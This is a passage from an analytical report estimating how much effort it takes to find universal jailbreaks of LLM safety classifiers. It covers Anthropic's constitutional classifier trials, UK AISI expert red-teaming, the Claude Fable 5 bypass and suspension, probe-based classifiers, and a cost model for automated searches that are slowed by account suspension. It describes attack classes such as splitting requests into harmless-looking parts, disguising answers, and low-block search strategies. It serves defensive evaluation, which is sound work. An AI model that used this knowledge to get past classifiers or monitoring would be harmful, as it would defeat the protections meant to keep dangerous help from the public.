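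Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000, including $25,000 in extra prizes for the two who had not won an advertised prize. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak. It must have meant this week, since the private trial produced none.

In total, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, holding more than 800,000 chats and spending an estimated 10,000 hours or more. Anthropic's main figures cover only the 339 people who passed at least one level. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, an average of about 11 hours each, compared with roughly half an hour for everyone else.

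Anthropic wanted to count people with some experience of jailbreaking and leave out the curious. But counting only people who passed the first level also leaves out anyone who worked hard and never passed it. If finding a universal jailbreak takes a crowd that includes such people, their hours should count too. The relevant total for the week is therefore between 3,700 and 10,000 hours, probably nearer 3,700 because most visitors left quickly.

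Anthropic's final estimate of the effort may also be slightly too low. The Decoder (2025) quotes a 9 February post by Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, saying that someone had passed all eight levels but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. He already put the effort at about 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages, nearly the same numbers that Anthropic published after the week had ended. Either people did little more work after his post, or the final report repeated an earlier estimate.

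Grading errors had little effect on the results. The grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, but most participants ran it again. Anthropic calculated that corrected grading would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. It also checked the work of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth, and the number of winners remained four.

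### What a single success says about the mean

A week with one success gives both a lower and an upper limit on the mean time to discovery. If successes are independent and equally likely in every hour, the number of successes in T hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean x = T/m, where m is the mean number of hours per success.

The lower end of the 95% range is the value of m at which a search this long would produce one success or none only 2.5% of the time. Any smaller mean should have led to more successes:

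e^(−x) × (1 + x) = 0.025, so x ≈ 5.57 and m ≈ 3,700 / 5.57 ≈ 660 hours

The upper end is the value at which even one success would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−x) = 0.025, so x ≈ 0.0253 and m ≈ 3,700 / 0.0253 ≈ 146,000 hours

The range is so wide because a single success could easily have been luck. With the same method, the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

| Trial and definition of success | Hours | Successes | 95% range for the mean, in hours |
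|---|---|---|---|
| Private, as Anthropic counted it | 4,720 | 0 | above about 1,600 |
| Private, including the report that relied on the software fault | 4,720 | 1 | 850 to 186,000 |
| Public, universal jailbreak only | 3,700 | 1 | 660 to 146,000 |
| Public, including the borderline case | 3,700 | 2 | 510 to 15,300 |
| Public, anyone who answered all eight questions | 3,700 | 4 | 360 to 3,400 |
| Public, universal jailbreak only, all users | 10,000 | 1 | 1,800 to 395,000 |

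The top row has no upper limit because there were no successes, so the whole 5% risk of error falls on its lower limit. For the public week, the definition of success affects the upper limit most. Counting everyone who got answers to all eight questions lowers it from 146,000 hours to 3,400. That count would be more relevant to someone who wanted only those eight answers, but too generous for someone who planned to ask hundreds more questions, because some of the four strategies might have needed new work each time.

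The assumption of a constant success rate also fits the public week badly. All four winners finished in the last two of the seven days. If effort and the success rate had been the same every day, the chance of that would have been (2/7)⁴, or about one in 150. Prize money may have brought in more people after the second day, which would explain part of the pattern. The rest is probably because participants learned as they went. An eighth or ninth day might therefore have produced more winners than the average for the week suggests.

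The crowd's total is also far larger than the time the winners themselves needed. Two people working without sleep for all seven days could have spent at most 336 hours, less than a tenth of the 3,700. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of a system with the same two-classifier design, in which four jailbreaks that drew answers to every question at half detail took an average of 27 self-reported hours to find. The crowd's total is more relevant to a developer that expects thousands of people to attack its system, while a skilled attacker deciding whether to try would care more about the finders' own hours, though these leave out the people who tried and failed.

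### Why the two trials cannot be pooled

Combining the two trials would give one universal jailbreak in 8,420 hours, with a 95% range of about 1,500 to 333,000 hours for the mean time to find one. This assumes that all those hours were spent attacking the same target under the same rules.

The targets differed in ways that affect the cost. The private trial tested a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic and covered all CBRN weapons, while the week-long public demonstration covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues describe an improved system with far fewer refusals but don't give a refusal rate for the demonstration. If the demonstration's thresholds were more lenient, each hour of attack was more likely to succeed.

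A strategy also had to work on ten questions in one trial and eight in the other, and a single extra hard question can decide whether a strategy counts as universal. Private participants got one retry for each report after learning which of their answers had passed, while the public could keep trying against the automated grader.

Anthropic selected the private participants for skill, effort and ethics, while anyone could join the public week. It counted private participants as active if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, but counted public participants only if they had passed a level. Someone who was blocked repeatedly and never got an answer would therefore be counted in the private trial but not in the public one.

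The numbers are too small to show that the public system was weaker than the private one, even though only the public system was broken. If both had been equally hard to break, and exactly one universal jailbreak had been found in the 8,420 hours, there would have been a 44% chance of finding it in the public week, because 44% of the hours were spent there.

### Whether the public test was easier than a real attack

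Sharma and colleagues give two reasons why a real attacker would have had a harder time than the participants. One is that the automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone building a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked, which is slow and difficult. This argument is strong if the attacker is a novice who cannot judge the answers, the case Anthropic worries about most, but weaker if the attacker is a trained chemist, who could spot many bad answers by reading them.

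The other reason is that Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. In normal service, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers against whatever those users had found. The participants would have been easy to notice, since the 339 whom Anthropic counted held nearly 900 chats each. The winners needed at least five days, so a developer that responded within a day or two might have fixed the weaknesses before anyone had finished. How much this would have added to the cost depends on how quickly Anthropic could respond, which the demonstration did not test.

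Other features of the week made jailbreaking harder than it would be in a real attack. The week ended just when people had begun to succeed, while a determined attacker could continue for months. The prizes went only to the first to finish, and Anthropic decided on the extra prizes afterwards, so once someone had won, the others had little financial reason to carry on. Competitors also had reason to keep their discoveries to themselves, whereas people with a shared purpose could have divided the work.

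The contest also required more than an attacker may need. On the day the demonstration opened, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he was disappointed by the focus on a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The results partly support his objection. Three of the four winners failed to find an undisputed universal jailbreak, yet each got detailed answers to all eight questions. A real attacker could use several partial jailbreaks and would not have to convince a judge that they were one strategy.

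Willison's objection is weaker for weapons that require many steps, since a few answers may be of little use without the rest. But combining strategies could still reduce the effort needed to get the full set. For a novice working alone, the lack of a grader and the risk of an investigation would probably outweigh this advantage. A skilled group with months to spare would depend less on the grader and gain more from combining its discoveries, so the week of public testing may well overstate the effort such a group would need.

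## Deployed safeguards under expert testing, from May 2025

Classifier safeguards moved from trials into products in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with them in May, three months after the company's public demonstration. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, with several layers of safeguards.

Crowds did most of the testing in Anthropic's trials, but much of the evidence on deployed systems comes from small teams of specialists who test by arrangement with the developer, often before release. UK AISI runs one of these teams. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research covering more than 30 frontier systems.

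### How UK AISI tests safeguards

UK AISI's staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that break the developer's policies. They may use a public jailbreak or develop a new one for the target model. They call a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to one model, and they record how much expert time it took to find.

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It says these jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information, with answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This accuracy is close to the helpful-only standard in Anthropic's trials. But UK AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret to prevent misuse, so readers can't see how many requests a jailbreak had to cover.

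UK AISI thinks safeguards are useful even if experts can always break them, because they give governments and companies time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability will eventually appear in poorly safeguarded models. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay the point at which that ability is cheap and widely available. On this view, a safeguard that specialists can beat is still worth having, provided that the people it is meant to stop would find it hard to beat.

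Developers also change their safeguards in response to testing, so a published time for finding a jailbreak may describe a version that no longer exists. Anthropic reports that American and British government testers found a sophisticated universal jailbreak of its safeguards, and that it responded with a fundamental redesign rather than a single patch.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The trends report's main comparison covers two leading systems, labelled Model A and Model B, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Both tests concerned biological misuse. For Model A, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the attack succeeded on 98% of requests. For Model B, this took more than seven hours and required a new, complex attack, which succeeded on 89%. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, which UK AISI rounds to 40.

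This comparison used a lower pass mark than the one UK AISI describes for its jailbreaks in general. The percentages measure how often the model complied with requests it had been trained to refuse, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

The two attacks also had different success rates. If every request had the same independent chance of success, an attack that works 98% of the time would have about an 82% chance of getting answers to all ten questions in a set like Anthropic's, compared with about 31% for an attack that works 89% of the time. A tester who required all ten answers might have needed much longer than seven hours on Model B, so the 40-fold figure may understate the difference by that standard.

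The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the result as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak. The institute says the progress followed new safety training, extra monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks, but it does not estimate how much each contributed.

### How much two times can show

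The weakness in Model A was already public, so the ratio compares the effort of copying a jailbreak with the effort of discovering one. The difference is still real for an attacker, but it doesn't show that discovery became 40 times harder.

Luck could also account for some of the gap. Let q be the true ratio between the mean discovery times for Model B and Model A. If the chance of success is constant throughout each test, the probability of seeing a ratio of 42 or more is

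P(ratio ≥ 42) = q / (q + 42)

If the two models were equally hard to break, q would be 1 and the probability would be 1/43, or about 2.3%. Setting the expression to 0.025 and then to 0.975 gives a 95% range for q of about 1.1 to 1,600. The data thus favour a real increase but do little to pin down its size. The range is only a rough guide, because the assumption of a constant chance is a poor fit for a ten-minute search for a known weakness.

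UK AISI also chose this pair as an example of progress. Among ten separate pairs of equally robust models, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one newer model took 42 times as long to break as the older one. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the result, because UK AISI found other large differences between systems, but it may have made this difference look larger than usual.

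The testers' skill and access affect each test's time more than the ratio between the two times. UK AISI partners with developers, which can give its experts early access and accounts that stay open after repeated violations. Outsiders may have neither, and UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. If the experts had the same advantages in both tests, dividing one time by the other cancels much of the effect. The ratio could be well above 40 for novices, because they could copy a public jailbreak almost as fast as an expert but would struggle to invent a new one. The experts had also gained experience by the time they tested Model B, which would have shortened the second test.

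### Uneven protection

UK AISI published three other comparisons, all based on the time experts took to develop a strong universal jailbreak.

| What differed | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, with biological requests in both cases | 30 minutes | More than 10 times as long |
| Type of request, on the same model | 10 minutes, non-biological | 5 hours, biological |
| Access to the model's weights | 20 minutes, open | 5 hours, closed |

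The comparison of request types is the most informative because the model stayed the same. Experts needed 30 times as long for biological requests as for others, nearly as large a gap as between Model A and Model B. This is probably because developers often build extra monitoring for one kind of misuse and rely on the model's refusal training for the rest. Protection is uneven even within a category. UK AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

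UK AISI does not name the makers of Model A and Model B. If different companies made them, part of the 40-fold difference could reflect the companies' priorities rather than six months of progress, since recent models from two developers differed by a factor of more than ten.

Users can download an open-weight model, switch off any separate classifier and cheaply remove the refusal training. The developer cannot patch copies that users have already downloaded.

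More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to jailbreak if the classifier monitoring it is too weak to understand the exchange between the attacker and the model. UK AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into its defences. The hours needed to find a jailbreak will therefore not rise automatically as models improve.

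### GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5

By 2026, developers were also asking outside experts to test their safeguards against cyber misuse, such as writing malicious software or breaking into networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) mentions targeted red-teaming for cybersecurity and biology. UK AISI then reported that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests. It took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder, and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak also worked in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent.

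Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, so a jailbreak has to get Fable 5 itself to answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a series of realistic offensive tasks that Anthropic wrote for the cyber tests, some needing only a few actions and others long sequences. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would show that the safeguards had worked and not that the task was too hard. It stated in advance that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

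The table lists these tests alongside UK AISI's earlier results. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes a bypass reported after the launch. A blank cell means the source for that row gives no detail.

| Date | Tester and target | Domain | Time spent | Access | Result | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | UK AISI, Model A | Biology | 10 minutes | Partnership with developer | Public weakness worked on 98% of requests | |
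| Six months later | UK AISI, Model B | Biology | Over 7 hours | Partnership with developer | New universal jailbreak worked on 89% | |
| April 2026 | UK AISI, GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Requests supplied by OpenAI | Universal jailbreak, including agent tasks | Several updates; UK AISI could not verify the final version |
| June 2026 | UK AISI, Fable 5 | Cyber | A few hours | Final launch safeguards | Jailbreak for single questions | |
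| June 2026 | UK AISI, Fable 5 | Cyber | About 2 more days | Final launch safeguards | Some steps of agent tasks, but no reliable completion | |
| June 2026 | Public bounty, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Cyber | About 1,000 hours | Contest interface only | Two single-task jailbreaks, none universal | |
| June 2026 | Private bounty, Fable 5 | Cyber | | Contest interface only | No jailbreak in 2,000 submissions | |
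| June 2026 | Trajectory Labs, mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Cyber | Two efforts of about 5 days each | Example tasks supplied | Several single-task jailbreaks, none universal | |
| June 2026 | 10a Labs, mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Cyber | About 20 hours | Example task supplied | No success on a ransomware task | |
| June 2026 | ALICE, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Cyber | | Example tasks supplied | No task completed | |
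| June 2026 | Amazon researchers, Fable 5 | Cyber | | | Narrow bypass | Yes, blocked in over 99% of cases |

The UK AISI rows do not support a ranking of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. UK AISI said that the time and effort involved in its Fable 5 testing did not measure the relative robustness of the model's safeguards and were not directly comparable with its tests of other models. The Fable 5 results were interim findings from a short test, and staff had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks.

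The effort needed to jailbreak Fable 5 also depends on what the attacker wants. Experts developed a jailbreak in a few hours that got answers to separate hacking questions, but after more than two days they had not found one that got the model to carry out a whole attack. Anthropic reports no universal jailbreak because it counts only strategies that unlock most or all of the cyber tasks. A test made up of single questions might have recorded a universal jailbreak on the first day.

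### What the Fable 5 searches imply about cost

The public bounty was the largest search, with about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. Anthropic estimates that this took "on the order of 1,000 hours". By the rule of three, the mean time to find a universal jailbreak under those conditions is more than about 330 hours. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement published the same day as the system card, refers to more than 1,000 hours of testing but does not mention that the public participants attacked Opus 4.8. The classifier was the same, but the probe that examines the model's internal activity had to be trained separately for each model.

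Participants could not attack the model through Anthropic's API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. A real attacker with an ordinary developer account might be able to do both and need less time.

Anthropic's automated attacker did not have all of these restrictions. It was an agent built on a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 that could send up to 400 messages per attempt and go back whenever a classifier blocked it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its default safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. This is good evidence that the new safeguards made a large difference to one attacker on one set of tasks. The results don't give a discovery cost, because Anthropic reports how many tasks succeeded but not the total queries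 or money spent.

Another outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Yet UK AISI's experts developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours. The results probably differ because the partner used existing techniques, while UK AISI developed an attack specifically for Fable 5. Testing only public jailbreaks would have made Fable 5's protection against single questions look nearly perfect.

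The specialist companies' failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply a published technique and did not find a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, one such search implies a lower bound of only about 1.7 days on the mean time to find one. 10a Labs' 20 hours imply a lower bound of less than seven hours, and only for the single task it tried. These results are compatible with Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would last several days, but they would also be unsurprising if the true mean were two days.

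The other effort by Trajectory Labs shows how an update can create more work for an attacker. The company had developed a strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Even then, the strategy worked on only one of the harder tasks, exploiting a weakness in the Firefox browser.

Developers have also started to report computing time. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks, which is about 80 years of work for a single Nvidia A100 chip. This total covers OpenAI's search for weaknesses, including those it could then repair, so it is not the computing time needed to find one universal jailbreak.

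### Why cyber is harder to guard than biology

A classifier works best when harmful requests look different from harmless ones. UK AISI suggests that categories such as biological weapons production are easier to defend because few people have a legitimate reason to ask about them, so a developer can block those requests without inconveniencing many users.

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often do the same work. Both look for weaknesses in software, and companies hire professionals to break into their systems to show where the defences fail. Suppose 100 people send the same request to test a network and one of them is a criminal. Blocking the request turns away 99 legitimate users, while allowing it helps the criminal without a jailbreak. A more accurate classifier of the request's content cannot solve this problem, because the legitimate users differ from the criminal in who they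 are and whether they have permission, not in what they ask.

After the launch, Anthropic explained where it had drawn the line for Fable 5 by dividing cyber requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into networks, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
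| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin. A small jailbreak may unlock only requests within this margin, where the model's help is unlikely to be dangerous. With a larger margin, attackers have to disguise seriously harmful requests more thoroughly, but more legitimate users get answers from the weaker model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model. At launch, the company said that all its classifiers together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

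Red-teaming times are harder to compare between biology and cybersecurity because a developer can make jailbreaks take longer to find by blocking more harmless requests, which usually reduces a model's usefulness more in cybersecurity. UK AISI's times were similar for GPT-5.5 on cyber requests (six hours) and Model B on biological ones (seven hours), but the two systems may have blocked very different shares of legitimate requests.

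Success also means different things in biology and cyber tests. Biology tests mostly measure whether the model gives a detailed and accurate answer, which the user would then have to carry out in a laboratory. In cyber, the model can do much of the harmful work itself by running tools over many steps, which gives the classifier more chances to detect the attack than a single answer does. 10a Labs found that Fable 5's classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of it had appeared, and not only to suspicious words. This would help explain why UK AISI progressed quickly on single questions and slowly on agent tasks.

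Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. By the time of Fable 5, Anthropic had decided that this was no longer enough, partly because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and partly because models had become more useful in real scientific work. At launch, Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. This narrowed the contrast between the domains, since the classifiers now blocked ordinary work by biologists as well as security professionals.

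### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not detail its security concern, but the company understood that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak.

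Anthropic's account of 30 June is more definite. It says the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software weaknesses. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness.

Anthropic described this as a narrow jailbreak that reached only the safety margin. The company tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, but outsiders could check the comparison with other models if they had the Amazon report.

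Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this change made the classifiers flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic said the same day that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model and that expert researchers were still looking. The next day, Bove (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored global access.

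## Second-generation classifiers and automated search, early 2026

Fable 5's safeguards combine a classifier with a probe that examines the model's internal activity. Anthropic published a design of this kind in January 2026, in a paper by Cunningham and colleagues on Constitutional Classifiers++. They wanted to close gaps in the first generation of classifiers and build a system that needed much less compute. They also compared systems by how many queries it took to find a weakness, which matters more when software does the searching.

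### Reading the answer alongside the question

The first-generation output classifier saw only the model's answer. In further testing, Anthropic found two broad classes of attack that evaded it. Some attacks split a harmful request into parts that looked harmless separately. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that only someone who had read the prompt could tell what it meant.

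Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then reads the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when shown both sides of the conversation.

The attacks on the first-generation classifiers made the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers found the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that someone could develop a third that reduces the model's capability less.

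The exchange classifier increased the safeguards' compute use by 50%, because a larger model now read the answers. The remaining changes were mainly attempts to reduce this compute use.

### A cheap first screen

The researchers' next system used two classifiers in sequence. A small one read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a stronger one, which decided what to block. Because the small classifier could not block anything itself, its false alarms used some computing time but did not inconvenience users. The researchers could therefore set it to flag far more traffic than a developer could reasonably block.

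They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model writes each token, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent its processing at that point. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, the researchers calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

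The probe is also trained differently from the 2025 output classifier, which had to treat even the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmful. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe's score on the shared paragraph towards 50%, which is wrong for both. The researchers instead gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe already rated as most harmful, so the opening hardly counted. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

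In the final version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. The combination worked better than either part alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its text. That is plausible, but Anthropic cautioned in 2025 that probes still needed testing against adaptive attacks.

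Simple arithmetic explains most of the compute the probe saves. If running the stronger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, a first classifier a third of its size takes about 0.33, and sending 10% of traffic onward adds 0.10, for a total of 0.43. Replacing the first classifier with a probe that takes almost no compute and sends 5.5% onward reduces the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

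### Lower costs, with few refusals

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Anthropic built the system in the first row, a version of the first-generation design, for the comparison. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail a helpful-only model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
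|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The final system needs about 40 times less computing power than the exchange classifier and nearly 30 times less than the first-generation design. According to Anthropic, it would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The new architecture accounts for only part of the reduction, because updating the stronger classifier had already cut the computing needed to a third.

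How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. The final system flagged 0.05% of real requests during a month-long trial in December 2025. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it had reported for its original classifiers. Compared with the first-generation design in the table, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The clearest gain for the developer was therefore the lower cost, which makes it practical to screen all traffic.

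### What 1,736 hours of attacks found

Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop, and no attack that drew even half-detailed answers to all eight questions. By the rule of three, the mean time to find a universal jailbreak is more than about 580 hours for testers like these.

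The same result gives a lower bound of about 66,000 queries per universal jailbreak. This bound is weak because testers had found four universal jailbreaks of the first-generation design in 695,000 queries, an average of one per 174,000. The final system might be much harder to break, but 198,000 queries were too few to show that by this measure.

High-risk vulnerabilities are more common, so they give slightly more evidence. Testers found 14 across the first-generation design and the final system. If both were equally vulnerable to each query, the chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the final system would still be about 15%. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined. If they were as vulnerable to each query as the first-generation design, the chance of finding only eight of the 21 vulnerabilities in them would be about 5%.

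Anthropic also changed the rules between tests. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, which should have made them more productive. It raised rewards for universal jailbreaks but cut them for narrower ones, so participants had less reason to submit an attack that worked on only six questions. These changes could have raised or lowered the vulnerability rate.

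The finders' own hours suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to jailbreak universally, though there are very few cases. Finders spent an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks of the first-generation design, and 100 hours on the only one found for the exchange classifier. For comparison, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four winners of its public challenge needed an average of 50 hours to answer all eight questions.

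Bounty participants did not find a fully detailed universal jailbreak of the system with two classifiers in sequence. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A lower bound from the bounty programme would not have applied to these experts.

### Queries as a second unit of cost

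Cunningham and colleagues compared vulnerabilities per query because the four systems had received very different amounts of testing. They counted all queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a threshold meant to exclude people who had joined the programme to use the model for something other than testing.

The rule is reasonable, but it includes harmless queries from genuine testers, which lowers the vulnerability rate. It also excludes testers careful enough to have fewer than one in twenty queries refused, who are the attackers a developer would find hardest to notice.

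When people search by hand, hours and queries rise roughly together. The testers of the final system sent about 114 queries an hour, or one every half minute. A program sending ten queries a second would match their total of 198,000 in five and a half hours, without anyone working while it ran. Working time is therefore a poor measure of how much searching a program did. A query count measures this directly and can be converted into money.

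In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries costing $330, and had also beaten the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries costing $210.

At these prices, a thousand queries cost between about 25 and 50 cents. Seven hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour would cost more than $330, so for anyone who already has the software, human labour is by far the more expensive way to search. These sums are too small to include the labour of writing the software.

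UK AISI does not specify which version of Anthropic's classifiers it tested, so its result cannot be compared directly with the 198,000 queries in the bounty programme. Even against the same version, a person's query would not be equivalent to a program's, since a person may think for ten minutes before sending one. The $330 figure is also not comparable with the *AI Security Leaderboard* estimate of more than $14,000 for Fable 5, because that estimate came from static attacks on a later model.

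### Why a $330 search can cost much more

The price of queries doesn't include the risk of being banned, which grows as the classifiers block more queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) criticises earlier research for measuring the cost of attacks by total queries, which leaves out this risk. *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* makes the same point about content moderation.

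UK AISI notes that the search behind the February result sets off many flags along the way. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time may block each attempt correctly and still let the search continue. UK AISI therefore recommends that developers also monitor traffic in batches for suspicious patterns across requests.

Suppose a developer suspends an account after K blocked queries, and opening a new account costs the attacker A dollars. If the search takes N queries at a price of p each, and the classifiers block a share s of them, its cost is roughly

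cost = N × p + (N × s / K) × A

The first part is the bill for queries and the second is the cost of replacing suspended accounts.

In two hypothetical searches, each query costs $0.0005 and each new account costs $20. The fast search needs 600,000 queries, and the classifiers block half of them. The cautious search tries to avoid blocks, so it learns more slowly and needs six million queries, but the classifiers block only 1% of them.

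| Blocks before suspension | Fast search: accounts | Fast search: cost | Cautious search: accounts | Cautious search: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suspensions | 1 | $300 | 1 | $3,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 | $900 | 6 | $3,120 |
| 1,000 | 300 | $6,300 | 60 | $4,200 |
| 100 | 3,000 | $60,300 | 600 | $15,000 |

The fast search costs a tenth as much as the cautious one without suspensions, but four times as much with suspension after 100 blocks. An attacker facing strict enforcement would therefore do better with the cautious search, even though it takes ten times as many queries. Comparing query counts alone would wrongly favor the fast search. Suspension helps the developer whichever search the attacker uses, since even the cheaper one now costs 50 times the original $300.

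Opening accounts takes time as well as money. If each took half an hour, the 3,000 accounts in the last row would take 1,500 hours, which would bring back much of the labour that automation had saved. The formula also treats the accounts as unconnected, but a developer might notice that hundreds of new accounts were behaving alike and suspend them together, which could end the search regardless of the attacker's budget.

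A developer cannot simply set K very low, because classifiers also block legitimate users. If 0.05% of harmless requests were blocked, a business that sends a million a day would have about 500 blocked and would reach a limit of 100 in under five hours. Mistakes also affect some users more than others. In 2025, Anthropic's lighter classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of conversations about chemistry, so a chemist who held 300 such conversations could expect about ten more blocks. A workable rule would probably have to consider the share of requests blocked, or the content of those requests, as well as the number blocked.

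### What developers disclose about enforcement

OpenAI says in its GPT-5 guidance that an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It may also delay an answer while it runs further checks.

Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product. The company can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI block one person without blocking the others. OpenAI tells these companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The cost of a new account, A in the formula, therefore depends partly on checks that OpenAI doesn't run.

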